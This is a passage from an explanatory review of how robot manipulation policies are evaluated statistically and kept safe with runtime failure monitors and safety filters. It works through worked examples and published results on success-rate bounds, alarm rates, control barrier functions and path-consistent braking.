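Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, 2024) applied this kind of reasoning to a diffusion policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. With no other red object on the table, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts, so its success rate is at least 64.1% with 95% confidence. With a second red object, it succeeded in 4 of 50, which lowers the bound to 3.5%. Someone who requires a 60% success rate could deploy the robot in the first setting but not in the second.

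The method does not require knowledge of the network or the physics. It adds a random fraction to the number of successes before computing the bound, which makes the bound as tight as possible on average. Because the fraction is random, two teams with identical results can report slightly different bounds.

The same study also bounds scores that are not simply pass or fail. Let F(x) be the true share of runs that score *x* or worse, and Fₙ(x) the share observed in *n* runs. Then, with a chosen confidence,

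F(x) ≤ Fₙ(x) + ε for every x

With 50 runs and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.17. If an engineer scored each run by its peak contact force and none of the 50 exceeded 200 N, Vincent and colleagues' bound would still allow up to 17% of future runs to exceed that limit. The simpler 3/n calculation would allow up to about 6%, but it applies only to one force limit chosen in advance, whereas their bound holds for every limit at once.

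The team tested the method by changing the colours in five simulated tasks and computing 100 success-rate bounds per task, each from 40 rollouts. The bounds held in 90% to 97% of cases, close to the intended 95%. The plain averages from the same rollouts overestimated the success rate about half the time, as expected of an unbiased estimate.

### When the arithmetic stops working

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, conditions stay the same, and the policy does not change. Robot tests easily break all three assumptions.

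Runs that share a set-up are not fully independent. If an engineer tests five starting positions ten times each, the ten runs from one position tend to succeed or fail together. With *m* runs per position and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, *n* runs are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 50 runs are worth about nine. The 200 physical runs in the PAC-DP study, which repeated only 20 generated trajectories, are an extreme case. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) handles the problem by resampling whole tasks, with all their runs, when it calculates its intervals. More starting positions with fewer repeats would help more.

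Conditions can drift during a test, for instance as the sun sets. They can also differ between the laboratory and the customer's home, in which case more laboratory runs won't make the bound valid in the home.

Selective reporting inflates success rates in a way that readers can't see from the published figures. A policy with a true success rate of 50% has a 6% chance of succeeding in at least 14 of 20 rollouts (70%). If a team tests ten such policies and reports only the best, it has a 45% chance of reporting a success rate of 70% or more. The best-copy scores described earlier are inflated in the same way.

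Retraining produces a new policy, even with the same data and code, because training involves chance. If a company runs 30,000 rollouts without a failure and then releases a software update with a retrained policy, the 3/n formula applies only to the old policy. The old results are still a useful guide to the new one if the update is small.

### Stopping early

With an ordinary statistical test, it is a mistake to stop once the answer looks clear or to add runs if it doesn't. If two policies are equally good and engineers apply a 5% test at five evenly spaced points during the trial, the chance of falsely finding a difference rises to about 14%.

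A sequential test accounts for evaluators checking the results repeatedly during a trial. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP. The evaluators first choose the largest number of runs they can do. A computer then works out which pairs of success counts would justify stopping at each point in the trial, spreading the permitted 5% chance of error evenly over those points. The table shows when the test reached a decision. The simulated comparisons used a stricter error limit of 1%.

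| Comparison | Success rates | Most runs allowed | Runs per policy until a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill cleaning, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 500 | 13 |
| Towel folding, shorter and longer training | 56% and 92% | 500 | 23 |
| Carrot on plate, more and less clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Carrot on plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
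| Simulated eggplant in basket | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Simulated cube stacking | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

Large gaps between policies showed up quickly. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the two carrot comparisons would need a limit of about 500 runs per policy to give a confident answer, if the observed rates were the true ones. OpenVLA may well be better than Octo at this task, but a hundred attempts each were too few to tell, so the lack of a decision does not mean that the policies are equal.

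The towel test used five starting positions ten times each, so its result is more reliable for those positions than for others. A sequential test reduces the number of runs needed but does not make them more varied.

### Toyota's blind trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* is probably the most careful evaluation of diffusion policies so far, with 1,800 physical rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones. In each bundle of physical rollouts, every policy ran once from the same starting scene, in random order so that a change in lighting would not favour one policy over another. Operators recreated the scene by matching the live camera view to a stored picture, and did not know which policy they were running.

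The evaluators also filled in a checklist of intermediate steps, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 recorded runs, some from earlier rounds of testing, and found a 2.3% discrepancy in the success results. A discrepancy that small hardly matters when comparing success rates of 50% and 80%, but scoring mistakes could easily outnumber real failures if the failure occurs only once in a thousand runs.

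With 50 physical runs per task, policy and condition, a simple comparison can reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from one of about 77%, but not from one much closer to 50%. With 200 simulated runs, it can distinguish 50% from 64%. This limited what the Toyota team could conclude about single tasks. On five new, long tasks, such as slicing an apple, the team could distinguish the fine-tuned policies from the single-task ones by success rate on only two, but by the share of intermediate steps completed on four. Partial scores give more information per run, and a checklist could also record dropped knives and hard impacts.

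Even this study's results apply only to the particular networks it tested, because the team did not measure how much the results would vary if it trained each policy again, which would be very expensive. The team also discovered after the evaluation that it had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the physical trials would have cost too much, so the physical results still come from a network trained with this error. The team instead compared corrected and uncorrected networks in simulation. The difference was small under normal conditions, but the corrected network did better under changed ones. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, because they use too few runs for the size of the effects they report.

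### Looking for failures

Random testing uses many runs on scenes that are easy or hopeless. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) instead concentrates on the boundary between success and failure. Its first stage simulated 20,000 pick-and-place attempts, half on each of two robot arms, in scenes spread evenly over up to eight properties, such as friction, mass and the number of obstacles. The second stage simulated another 10,000 attempts on one of the arms, in the ranges where that arm had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time.

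The result is a map of risk. For a given mass *m* in kilograms, the arm is as likely to fail as to succeed when the friction coefficient is

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

This gives 0.43 for a 100 g object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. (The paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which does not match its formula.) The type of failure also changed with friction. The arm mostly ran out of time on slippery objects, while collisions were the most common failure at the highest friction levels. A success rate would make the high-friction scenes look better, although their failures are more dangerous.

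The evidence that the second stage helps is weaker. Kim measured how well a simple model of the results ranked failed runs as riskier than successful ones. The score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.754 to 0.780, but the second stage also doubled the data for that arm, so part of the gain may come from the extra runs. The controller was a hand-written script rather than a learned policy, and nobody has checked the map on a physical robot.

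Kim tested seven VLAs on a separate set of 68 scenes. None ever succeeded, even in ordinary scenes, while the script succeeded in all 68. One of them, a version of GR00T N1.6, had scored 97.65% on LIBERO-Spatial in a different simulator. Kim takes this as evidence that academic benchmarks do not predict readiness for industry. However, the failures may also come from how the models were connected to the new simulator. For example, GR00T had trained with two cameras, and the description of the test mentions only one. Either way, a search cannot find the boundary between success and failure if a policy never succeeds.

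Other methods automate the search further. Kim describes adaptive stress testing, in which a second learning system looks for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. Developers have used it mainly for self-driving cars. Predictive red-teaming estimates whether a policy would succeed in a new scene without running the policy. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that this method's predictions rank conditions in much the same order as physical tests do.

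All such searches can miss a danger that depends on something their designers did not think to vary. The eight properties that ROBOGATE varies, for example, do not include the presence of a person's hand. The searches also do not measure how often a robot will fail in use. The same arm with the same script succeeded in 33% of first-stage runs and 64% of second-stage runs, only because the scenes were different.

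### Can simulation replace physical trials?

A simulator can produce the thousands of runs that physical testing cannot, but more runs do not remove its errors. If it makes every object a little too easy to grip, a million runs will give a precise overestimate of the success rate. In the Toyota trials, by contrast, two tasks went better on the physical robot than in simulation. For one of them, turning a mug upright, the likely reason was that the simulator stopped each attempt at a fixed time, while human operators let the robot finish.

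Badithela and colleagues correct such errors with a few physical runs. They test the policy in *n* scenes both physically and in simulation, and in *N* further scenes in simulation only. The estimate is

average of (physical − simulated) over the *n* pairs + average of the *N* simulated results

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated scenes. In 60 scenes run both in simulation and on the physical robot, it succeeds 82% of the time in simulation and 70% on the robot. Applying this difference of −12 points to the 80% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 68%. Running more simulations reduces only the uncertainty in the 80%. The uncertainty in the correction depends on how much the simulator and the robot disagree from scene to scene, and it limits how precise the estimate can get, however many simulations are run.

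The team tried this with 60 pairs at a time, scoring partial success as well as full success.

| Policy | Correlation between simulated and physical scores | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, many objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

These reductions are useful, but a company would still need roughly three quarters of its physical trials. For the diffusion policy, each pair also averaged five physical rollouts, so 60 pairs required 300 rollouts. The last row is the most worrying for safety because once π0 succeeded most of the time, the simulator no longer predicted which attempts would fail.

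Learned video models avoid the work of building a simulator by predicting what the cameras would see. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), one such model received the first image and the policy's actions from each of 90 sessions for six policies, and generated the rest of the video. GPT-5 then judged whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted success rates of the six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones.

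This result is striking but rests on only six averages. It shows that the model can rank policies, which is easier than predicting whether a particular attempt will fail. The model also received the actions in advance, so the test does not show what happens when a policy reacts to the generated images, where a small error could change the next command. Judging success from video also does not measure force.

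### Why success rates reveal little about injuries

A robot that injures someone in 1 of every 10,000 tasks would, at 500 tasks a day, cause an injury about every 20 days. Yet a test of 200 rollouts has a 98% chance of containing no injuries. A robot that injures someone once in ten million tasks would almost certainly also show none in that test, and could have exactly the same success rate. As the studies of contact force showed, a harmful run may even count as a success.

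The 30,000 clean runs from the earlier calculation would help only if they included dangerous situations. If a person is within reach in 1% of them, the test contains 300 relevant runs. Those runs support an injury rate below 1% when a person is nearby, a bound 100 times weaker than the one for all runs. A robot moved to a busier kitchen would have people within reach more often, so its overall injury rate would rise even though the policy had not changed.

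It is therefore more efficient to stage the hazard by placing an instrumented dummy hand in the robot's path and recording the force in every run. Such a test can show that a policy is dangerous in far fewer runs than it takes to show that one is safe. If the robot strikes the dummy too hard once in ten runs, engineers can be 95% confident that it does so more than once in 200 such encounters. To show with the same confidence that it does so less than once in 10,000, they would need 30,000 encounters without a hard strike.

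## Can a monitor detect a failure in time to act?

Tests before deployment will miss some rare failures, so it also makes sense to look for failures while the robot is working. A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that watches a running policy and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. The robot can then stop, try to recover or call a person. Manganaris and colleagues note that monitoring scales much better than stricter forms of verification but gives weaker guarantees.

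If engineers can write an explicit rule, such as a minimum distance from a wall, a monitor can check whether the robot follows it. Nobody has a formula for detecting when a towel is being folded badly, so most monitors for learned policies look for indirect signs of trouble.

| What the monitor reads | Failures it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar camera images or joint positions | Changed scenes, dropped objects | Also reacts to harmless changes |
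| Disagreement between successive action chunks | Erratic motion | Misses smooth motion toward the wrong result |
| The policy's internal features | Failures that resemble earlier ones | Usually needs examples of failed runs |
| A vision-language model's judgement of progress | Stalling, or smooth motion toward the wrong result | Slow |

An arm that jerks between two ways of grasping a cup produces inconsistent action chunks. But if it smoothly places the cup on the wrong shelf, its chunks are consistent, so a monitor needs some information about the task to detect the mistake.

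### Sentinel, from score to alarm

Agia describes a monitor called Sentinel, which has one part that detects erratic motion and another that detects lack of progress. The first part, STAC, compares successive chunks of predicted commands. Suppose a policy predicts 16 commands and executes eight before predicting again. The last eight commands of the old chunk and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree.

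Comparing one old chunk with one new chunk would not work for a diffusion policy, because random noise alone can send one to the left of an obstacle and the other to the right. STAC therefore draws many chunks at each prediction and measures the statistical distance between the old collection and the new one. If both collections contain equal numbers of left-hand and right-hand routes, the distance is close to zero. If the old chunks all go left and the new ones all go right, it is large. The score is the sum of these distances so far:

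η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

To set the threshold, engineers record the final scores of, say, 50 successful runs and take the 95th percentile. An alarm sounds when a new run's score exceeds that value.

Suppose successful runs make about 30 comparisons, each adding 0.1 to a running total, and the alarm threshold is 4. An erratic run that adds 0.3 each time passes the threshold at the 14th comparison. With one comparison every 0.8 seconds, the alarm comes after about 11 seconds.

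The second part uses GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to judge whether the robot is failing. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The video is essential, since the model flagged every successful run of a box-closing task as a failure when it received only a single image.

Agia tested Sentinel on diffusion policies, in simulation and on a physical robot that pushes a chair into place. In the simulated task, two mobile arms close a box, and the test boxes differed in size and shape from those in the demonstrations. The threshold came from 50 successful runs in simulation and 10 on the physical robot.

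| Task | Monitor | Failures caught | Good runs wrongly flagged | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing unfamiliar boxes (simulated) | STAC | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| | GPT-4o | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| | Both | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |
| Pushing a chair (physical) | STAC | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| | GPT-4o | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| | Both | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

In simulated tests where most failures involved a lack of progress, STAC alone caught 44% of failures, while the two parts together caught 93%. Three monitors that detect unfamiliar images raised false alarms on every successful run with the altered boxes.

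The physical test had only 10 failed and 10 successful runs. The monitor caught all 10 failures and raised a false alarm in one successful run. These results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69% and a true false-alarm rate as high as 45%.

### How do later monitors compare?

Sentinel's running total can pass the threshold just because a run lasts a long time. In the example above, a robot that stalls while adding the normal 0.1 per comparison will eventually pass it. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, concluded that totals of this kind catch failed runs mainly because those runs last longer. Their monitor, FIPER, instead adds up scores over a short recent window.

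FIPER raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's possible actions are also unusually scattered. Two tight groups of actions, one to the left and one to the right, do not count as scattered. Across three simulated and two physical tasks, its best version caught 91% of failures but wrongly flagged 35% of successful runs. It caught the failures on average 30% of the way through the time limit.

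*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested FAIL-Detect, which also needs no failed runs, on a physical two-armed robot. Its best-performing score comes from a flow-matching model that turns familiar observations into ordinary random noise and unfamiliar ones into values far outside the normal range of that noise. The alarm threshold varies during the task. Computing the score took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 sampled chunks.

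*SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small network on a VLA's internal features, using both successful and failed runs. The study tested the network on tasks left out of its training, in simulation and on physical robots.

Each of these studies used its own tasks, so their figures are hard to compare. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested several monitors on the same recordings of a physical robot controlled by π0.5. Its own monitor, also called ReAP, estimates the risk in the current image and predicts the risk after the next chunk of actions, before the arm executes it. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing scores 50%.

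| Monitor | Needs failed runs? | Fold cloth | Stack plates | Pick cubes | Computing time, including 67 ms for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | No | 61% | 72% | 55% | 224 ms |
| FAIL-Detect's score | No | 65% | 89% | 63% | 77 ms |
| FIPER | No | 51% | 76% | 80% | 225 ms |
| SAFE | Yes | 69% | 89% | 68% | 67 ms |
| ReAP | Yes | 71% | 90% | 80% | 81 ms, plus 10 ms for the current image |

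Examples of failed runs seem to help a monitor detect failures, although Liu and colleagues set up the competing monitors themselves. Examples of dangerous failures are also hard to collect safely. FIPER did no better than guessing on the cloth task but matched the best monitor on the cube task, so a company would have to test a monitor on its own task before relying on it.

Two other monitors from 2026 did better on narrower jobs. *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used two physical arms and no labelled failures. It predicts which part of the image the arm will move through and checks there for lasting changes that the robot's own motion does not explain. It caught 97% of lasting obstructions in the arm's path. It reacted to 4% of irrelevant changes elsewhere in the scene, compared with 26% for a version of FIPER.

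However, PATCH is a poor guide to safety around people. Its benchmark includes cases in which a hand or towel briefly enters the work area and then leaves, and it counts an alarm in these cases as a mistake. PATCH raised no alarm in 93% of them. Ignoring brief intrusions makes sense for finishing a task, but someone whose hand is near a moving arm would want the arm to stop.

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor developed at Siemens that uses a vision-language model trained on recordings with labelled failures and task phases. In 40 physical trials of packing reels, RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures and never triggered a recovery by mistake. With only 40 trials, the true rate of mistaken recoveries could still be about 7%.

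### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if the robot rarely fails. Suppose 2% of runs fail, and a monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs. In 1,000 runs:

- 20 fail, and the monitor catches 18 of them;
- 980 succeed, and the monitor flags 49 of them.

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are correct. At 500 tasks a day, someone would have to deal with about 34 alarms, 25 of them false, and may well start to ignore the alarms.

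Published tests include many failures, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be if failures were rare. In the chair task, half of the runs failed, and 10 of Sentinel's 11 alarms were correct. If only 2% of runs had failed, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 17% of its alarms would have been correct. At that failure rate, 5% of alarms from FIPER's best version would be correct.

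In the worked example, the monitor must wrongly flag no more than 1.8% of good runs for at least half of its alarms to be correct. A more reliable policy lowers this limit because it produces fewer failures to detect.

### What does the calibration guarantee cover?

Sentinel, FAIL-Detect and some versions of FIPER set their thresholds by conformal calibration, the method described earlier for bounding a new score. This guarantees a limit on false alarms. If a new run succeeds under the same conditions as the calibration runs, the chance of an alarm at any point during it is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. The method doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch a failure. That guarantee would require calibration on failed runs.

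A small calibration set also weakens the guarantee. With 10 successful runs, as in the chair task, even a threshold equal to the highest score leaves a 1 in 11 chance that a new successful run will exceed it and trigger a false alarm. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 runs.

The guarantee does not cover FIPER's best version, because that version sets a separate threshold for each moment and a run has many chances to exceed one. The version with a threshold designed to cover the whole run caught fewer failures (72%) and still flagged 16% of good runs, although its settings allowed only 1% to 10%. The excess false alarms probably occurred because many of the test runs took place in altered scenes, where the guarantee does not apply.

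Xu and colleagues calibrated FAIL-Detect on their physical robot under normal conditions, then crumpled the towel at the start, added a blue spatula, or replaced a white or grey towel with a green one. With several of the scores they tried, the monitor sometimes flagged almost every run, including the successful ones. Many of those successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

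The guarantee lapses when conditions change, which is also when the policy is most likely to fail. The policies succeeded in only 52% to 76% of runs in the altered scenes. Recalibrating in the new conditions helped, but someone first has to notice the change and collect successful runs there.

A change in conditions can also cause a failure that STAC misses, such as smooth motion toward the wrong place.

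Many successful runs break safety rules, so a monitor calibrated on them could treat slamming a cupboard door as normal. Engineers could avoid this by calibrating only on runs that were successful and safe.

### Is the alarm early enough?

Sentinel's detection time of 9.6 seconds in the chair task is measured from the start of the run, not from the robot's first mistake, so it does not show how much time was left to prevent harm. Agia states that Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they happen rather than predict them.

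STAC cannot react until the policy predicts its next chunk. In Sentinel's tests, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. A vision-language monitor in the PATCH study took 2.85 seconds, long enough for someone walking briskly to cover 4.6 metres, and some of its alarms arrived after the arm had touched the obstacle. These delays may be acceptable when a robot is slowly misfolding a towel, but not for impacts as brief as those Fan and colleagues recorded.

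ReAP's prediction is more promising here because it takes only 14 milliseconds more than the policy and can flag a chunk before the arm moves. But it learns from camera images and whether the task succeeded, so it has little basis for predicting how hard the gripper will hit a stove knob. It also cannot account for a person who steps in after the latest image is taken.

### What should the robot do after an alarm?

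Stopping, the obvious response to a failure, can also be dangerous. A robot that freezes while holding a hot pan over someone's lap leaves that person in danger, and opening the gripper would be worse. But if the gripper has trapped a finger, opening it may be the right response.

An arm that has stopped moving can still press on an obstacle. This happens when the arm is stiff and the controller freezes its target position behind the obstacle's surface. Moving the target back to the arm's actual position would remove most of the force.

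A good response to a failure depends on what the robot is holding and which part of the task it has reached. RoboMonitor estimates the task phase as well as the chance of failure, so a system can choose a different recovery for a missed grasp than for a failed handover. In reel-packing trials, 13 of the 15 recoveries it triggered worked, and the robot completed 35 of 40 trials. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026) describes a system that halts the robot as soon as a fast check reports failure with high confidence, and only then runs a slower model to find the cause and choose a recovery.

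PATCH's recovery system starts by holding the arm still, which preserves its grip and its place in the task. The arm then uses its own recovery skill if that won't disturb what it holds. Otherwise, the system calls on another robot or, as a last resort, a person. In the physical trials, one arm was folding a towel and another was putting a cup on a rack. When an obstacle blocked the first arm or the rack fell over, the other arm cleared the obstacle or put the rack back up, and the interrupted policy resumed.

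Zhou and colleagues ran 20 trials with each of three monitors connected to the same recovery system:

| Monitor | Correct alarm | Correct resumption | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATCH | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| FIPER-style monitor | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Vision-language model | 17 | 4 | 3 |

PATCH and the other two methods were all good at raising the alarm, but the other two were much worse than PATCH at recognising when it was safe to continue. Most detection studies do not measure this. PATCH relies on fixed, calibrated cameras, so its advantage may not carry over to a mobile robot. A robot holding a hot pan would also need a specific recovery skill, such as putting the pan down in a safe place, and these trials do not show whether a robot could choose one reliably.

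A system can also correct the motion continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. *GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used FAIL-Detect's score to steer a flow-matching policy away from unfamiliar states. The score needs no examples of failure, but the system was also trained in simulation with a reward for success. On a physical robot hand turning a screwdriver, steering raised success from 20% to 60% and cut drops from 80% to 25%, with 20 trials per method. It also helped the hand turn the screwdriver upright with the palm facing down.

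With the palm facing up, steering lowered the success rate from 30% to 10% and raised the drop rate from 5% to 20%. The screwdriver often rotated in a way that rarely happened in the simulation, so the system had not learned to correct it.

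## Can a separate safety layer keep the robot within safe limits?

A *safety filter* is a separate controller that changes or stops a commanded motion that could break a stated limit, such as a minimum distance from a person. It doesn't need to judge whether the task is going well. Because the filter can override any command, engineers can verify it instead of the policy. This is much easier, because they can calculate how far an arm travels before it stops. If the filter is correct and has its own sensors, the limit holds whether the policy makes an ordinary mistake, receives an altered image or contains a backdoor.

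### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a formula *h* for the margin of safety. It is positive while the robot is within the limit and zero at the limit itself. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast the margin changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

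Suppose a gripper moves in a straight line toward a hand and must stay at least 10 cm away. If *d* is the distance in metres, then h = d − 0.10. Approaching at speed *v* reduces the margin by *v* every second, so the rule becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.10)

With α = 2 per second, the speed limit is 1 m/s at a distance of 60 cm, 0.4 m/s at 30 cm and zero at 10 cm. If the policy commands a steady 0.3 m/s, the filter does not change the command until the gripper is 25 cm away, then gradually slows the gripper down.

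This version assumes the gripper can brake as hard as the rule requires. An arm that decelerates at 2 m/s² needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s, so a more conservative formula also subtracts the braking distance from the margin.

If the hand moves toward the gripper at speed *w*, the rule becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.10) − w. At 30 cm, with the hand approaching at 0.5 m/s, the highest allowed speed is −0.1 m/s, so the gripper has to back away. In three dimensions, the filter searches for the command that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the policy's own. That command can also move the arm sideways.

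### Why an override can make a cloned policy fail

Backing away or swerving keeps the arm clear of the obstacle but takes it to positions that don't appear in the demonstrations. The policy then has to continue from unfamiliar images, and its errors can compound.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a physical arm with an obstacle across the direct path in every run. They fine-tuned two VLAs on 200 demonstrations per task and added a barrier-function filter. The table shows how often the robot completed each task, with each figure based on 20 runs.

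| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5, sponge in basket | π0.5, close drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge in basket | GR00T N1.5, close drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no filter | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Direct paths, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Detours around obstacles, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The robot hit the obstacle in every run without the filter. The filter prevented all of these collisions, but π0.5 almost never completed the tasks with it on. Training on demonstrations that took curved or offset paths restored most of the success, even though no obstacle was present when the operators recorded them.

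Varied demonstrations did not make the filter unnecessary. With the filter off, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in only 80% of runs when trained on varied paths and 65% when trained on detours. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

### Braking along the planned path

Römer and colleagues take a different approach. Their *path-consistent* filter slows or stops the arm but never moves it off the path that the policy chose. It works as follows:

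1. The policy generates an action chunk. A planner turns the commands that the robot will execute into a smooth trajectory through every target, within the arm's limits on speed and acceleration.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter takes the next short piece of this trajectory and adds a stopping motion along the same path.
3. It computes two reachable sets, one containing everywhere the arm could be during this motion and the other everywhere the person could be.
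4. If the sets do not overlap, the arm executes the next piece. If they do, the arm may continue only if its energy is below the limit for the contact. Otherwise it carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check.

The person's reachable set can be large. If a sensor locates a hand to within 2 cm, the hand can move at 1.6 m/s, and sensing and stopping take a quarter of a second in total, the set extends 42 cm in every direction.

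The safety proof holds whatever the policy outputs, because the robot starts in a safe state and every step leaves it with a stopping motion that has already passed the check. The policy receives no speed measurements, so a slow or stationary arm does not give it inputs unlike those in training.

Römer and colleagues tested the filter on three robomimic tasks, with a ball moving across the tabletop in place of a person. The results table shows success over 100 rollouts.

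| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller, unsafe | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| New trajectory planner, filter off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Path-consistent filter, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| Path-consistent filter, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Braking caused almost none of the loss. Most of it, about 21 percentage points, was already present in the row with the filter off, where the arm followed the planned trajectory without ever braking for the ball. Römer and colleagues suspect small errors in converting hand positions into joint angles, which the ordinary controller does not need to do, rather than the replanning of the trajectory. The ordinary controller also executed eight commands per chunk, whereas the others executed two, so the simulation cannot separate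 these possible causes.

A test on the physical arm supports their explanation. In that test, the policy commanded joint angles directly, so no conversion was necessary. With nobody nearby, the policy succeeded in 93% of runs with or without the planner, and the planner made the robot 14% faster.

The team also tested the filter in the three tasks described earlier, in which the robot works near a person. The policies completed 80% of runs, about as many as without the filter, and never broke the safety condition. In the sorting task, the robot succeeded in 80% of runs with this filter and 43% with a barrier function.

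The feeding task shows how slowly a safe robot may have to move. The energy limit for a fork near an eye is 0.001 joules. An arm with an effective moving mass of 3 kg reaches that limit at 2.6 cm/s. The team also tried the task with a real person but did not report a success rate for that test.

Path-consistent braking works well when the obstacle is a person who will move out of the way. If a box stays across the path, as in the tests by Huang and colleagues, the arm will wait in front of it indefinitely. A robot in a cluttered kitchen would also need to plan around fixed objects.

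### Building limits into denoising

A filter corrects a chunk of actions after the policy has generated it, but engineers can also apply the limit during generation. The most common method, *guidance*, nudges the motion at every denoising step in the direction that lowers a penalty, such as one for being close to an obstacle.

Guidance brings back the averaging problem. It calculates the cost function on the policy's current estimate of the finished motion, which early in denoising is an average of the possible routes. That average may pass straight through the obstacle, where the cost function gives no reliable direction for correcting the motion.

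Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, compared guidance with several alternatives. *Rejection* draws new chunks until one is safe. *Projection* moves a finished chunk to the nearest safe one, which may be a motion the policy would hardly ever produce. Their own method, CS-Pi, projects the chunk, adds some noise back and lets the policy denoise it again, repeating this until the policy itself produces a safe chunk. The share of noise is

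δ / (k + δ)

where δ is how far the projection moved the chunk and *k* is a constant. After a small correction, the policy only touches up the motion. After a large one, it starts again from mostly noise and can switch to the other side of the obstacle.

In the simulated task, an arm takes a cube from a shelf among obstacles that were not there in training. In the physical task, a robot uses π0.5 to put an apple on a plate.

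| Method | Safe success, simulated | Collisions, simulated | Safe success, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3% | 80% | 10% |
| Guidance | 32% | 1% | 25% |
| Rejection | 35% | 39% | Not tested |
| SafeDiffuser (barrier function in each round) | 13% | 19% | Not tested |
| Projection | 55% | 6% | 40% |
| CS-Pi | 81% | 3% | 55% |

Guidance prevented nearly all collisions, but often by moving the arm away from the cube as well. Rejection failed because safe chunks were too rare to find within its limit of 100 draws. CS-Pi did best, but on the physical robot it succeeded in 11 of 20 runs and projection in 8 of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. There is also no proof that CS-Pi's repetition ever reaches a safe chunk. If it doesn't within a set number of rounds, the method can fall back on projection.

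Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, do prove that the finished sample satisfies the limit. Random noise almost never satisfies a strict limit, so they begin with a loose one:

h + ε ≥ 0

The method starts with ε large enough for the initial noise to pass and shrinks it to zero by the last round. A small correction in each round keeps the inequality true, so the finished chunk satisfies h ≥ 0. Most of the correction happens early, when the motion is still vague and changing it does little damage. The robot experiment used the method to limit how jerky a Push-T diffusion policy's motion could be, with no person involved.

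Such a proof covers only the commanded actions in the chunk, not what happens around the robot while it executes them, so a robot near people would still need a fast filter that can stop it mid-chunk.

### Filters learned from images

Nobody has a formula for the margin before sweets spill from a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore learned one from camera images. They trained a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions, on 1,300 recordings of a robot handling an open bag. In 150 of these, a demonstration spilled the sweets. The team labelled the images that showed a spill and used the labels to train a score ℓ that is negative after a spill. The filter then estimates

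V(now) = min( ℓ(now), highest V that any action can reach next )

A negative V means the robot cannot prevent a spill, even if no sweets have fallen yet. When V gets close to zero, a second learned policy takes over.

A diffusion policy that was deliberately trained badly spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills lost a single sweet. The filter also worked with bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which were stiffer than the bags in training. The team states that the method has no formal assurance.

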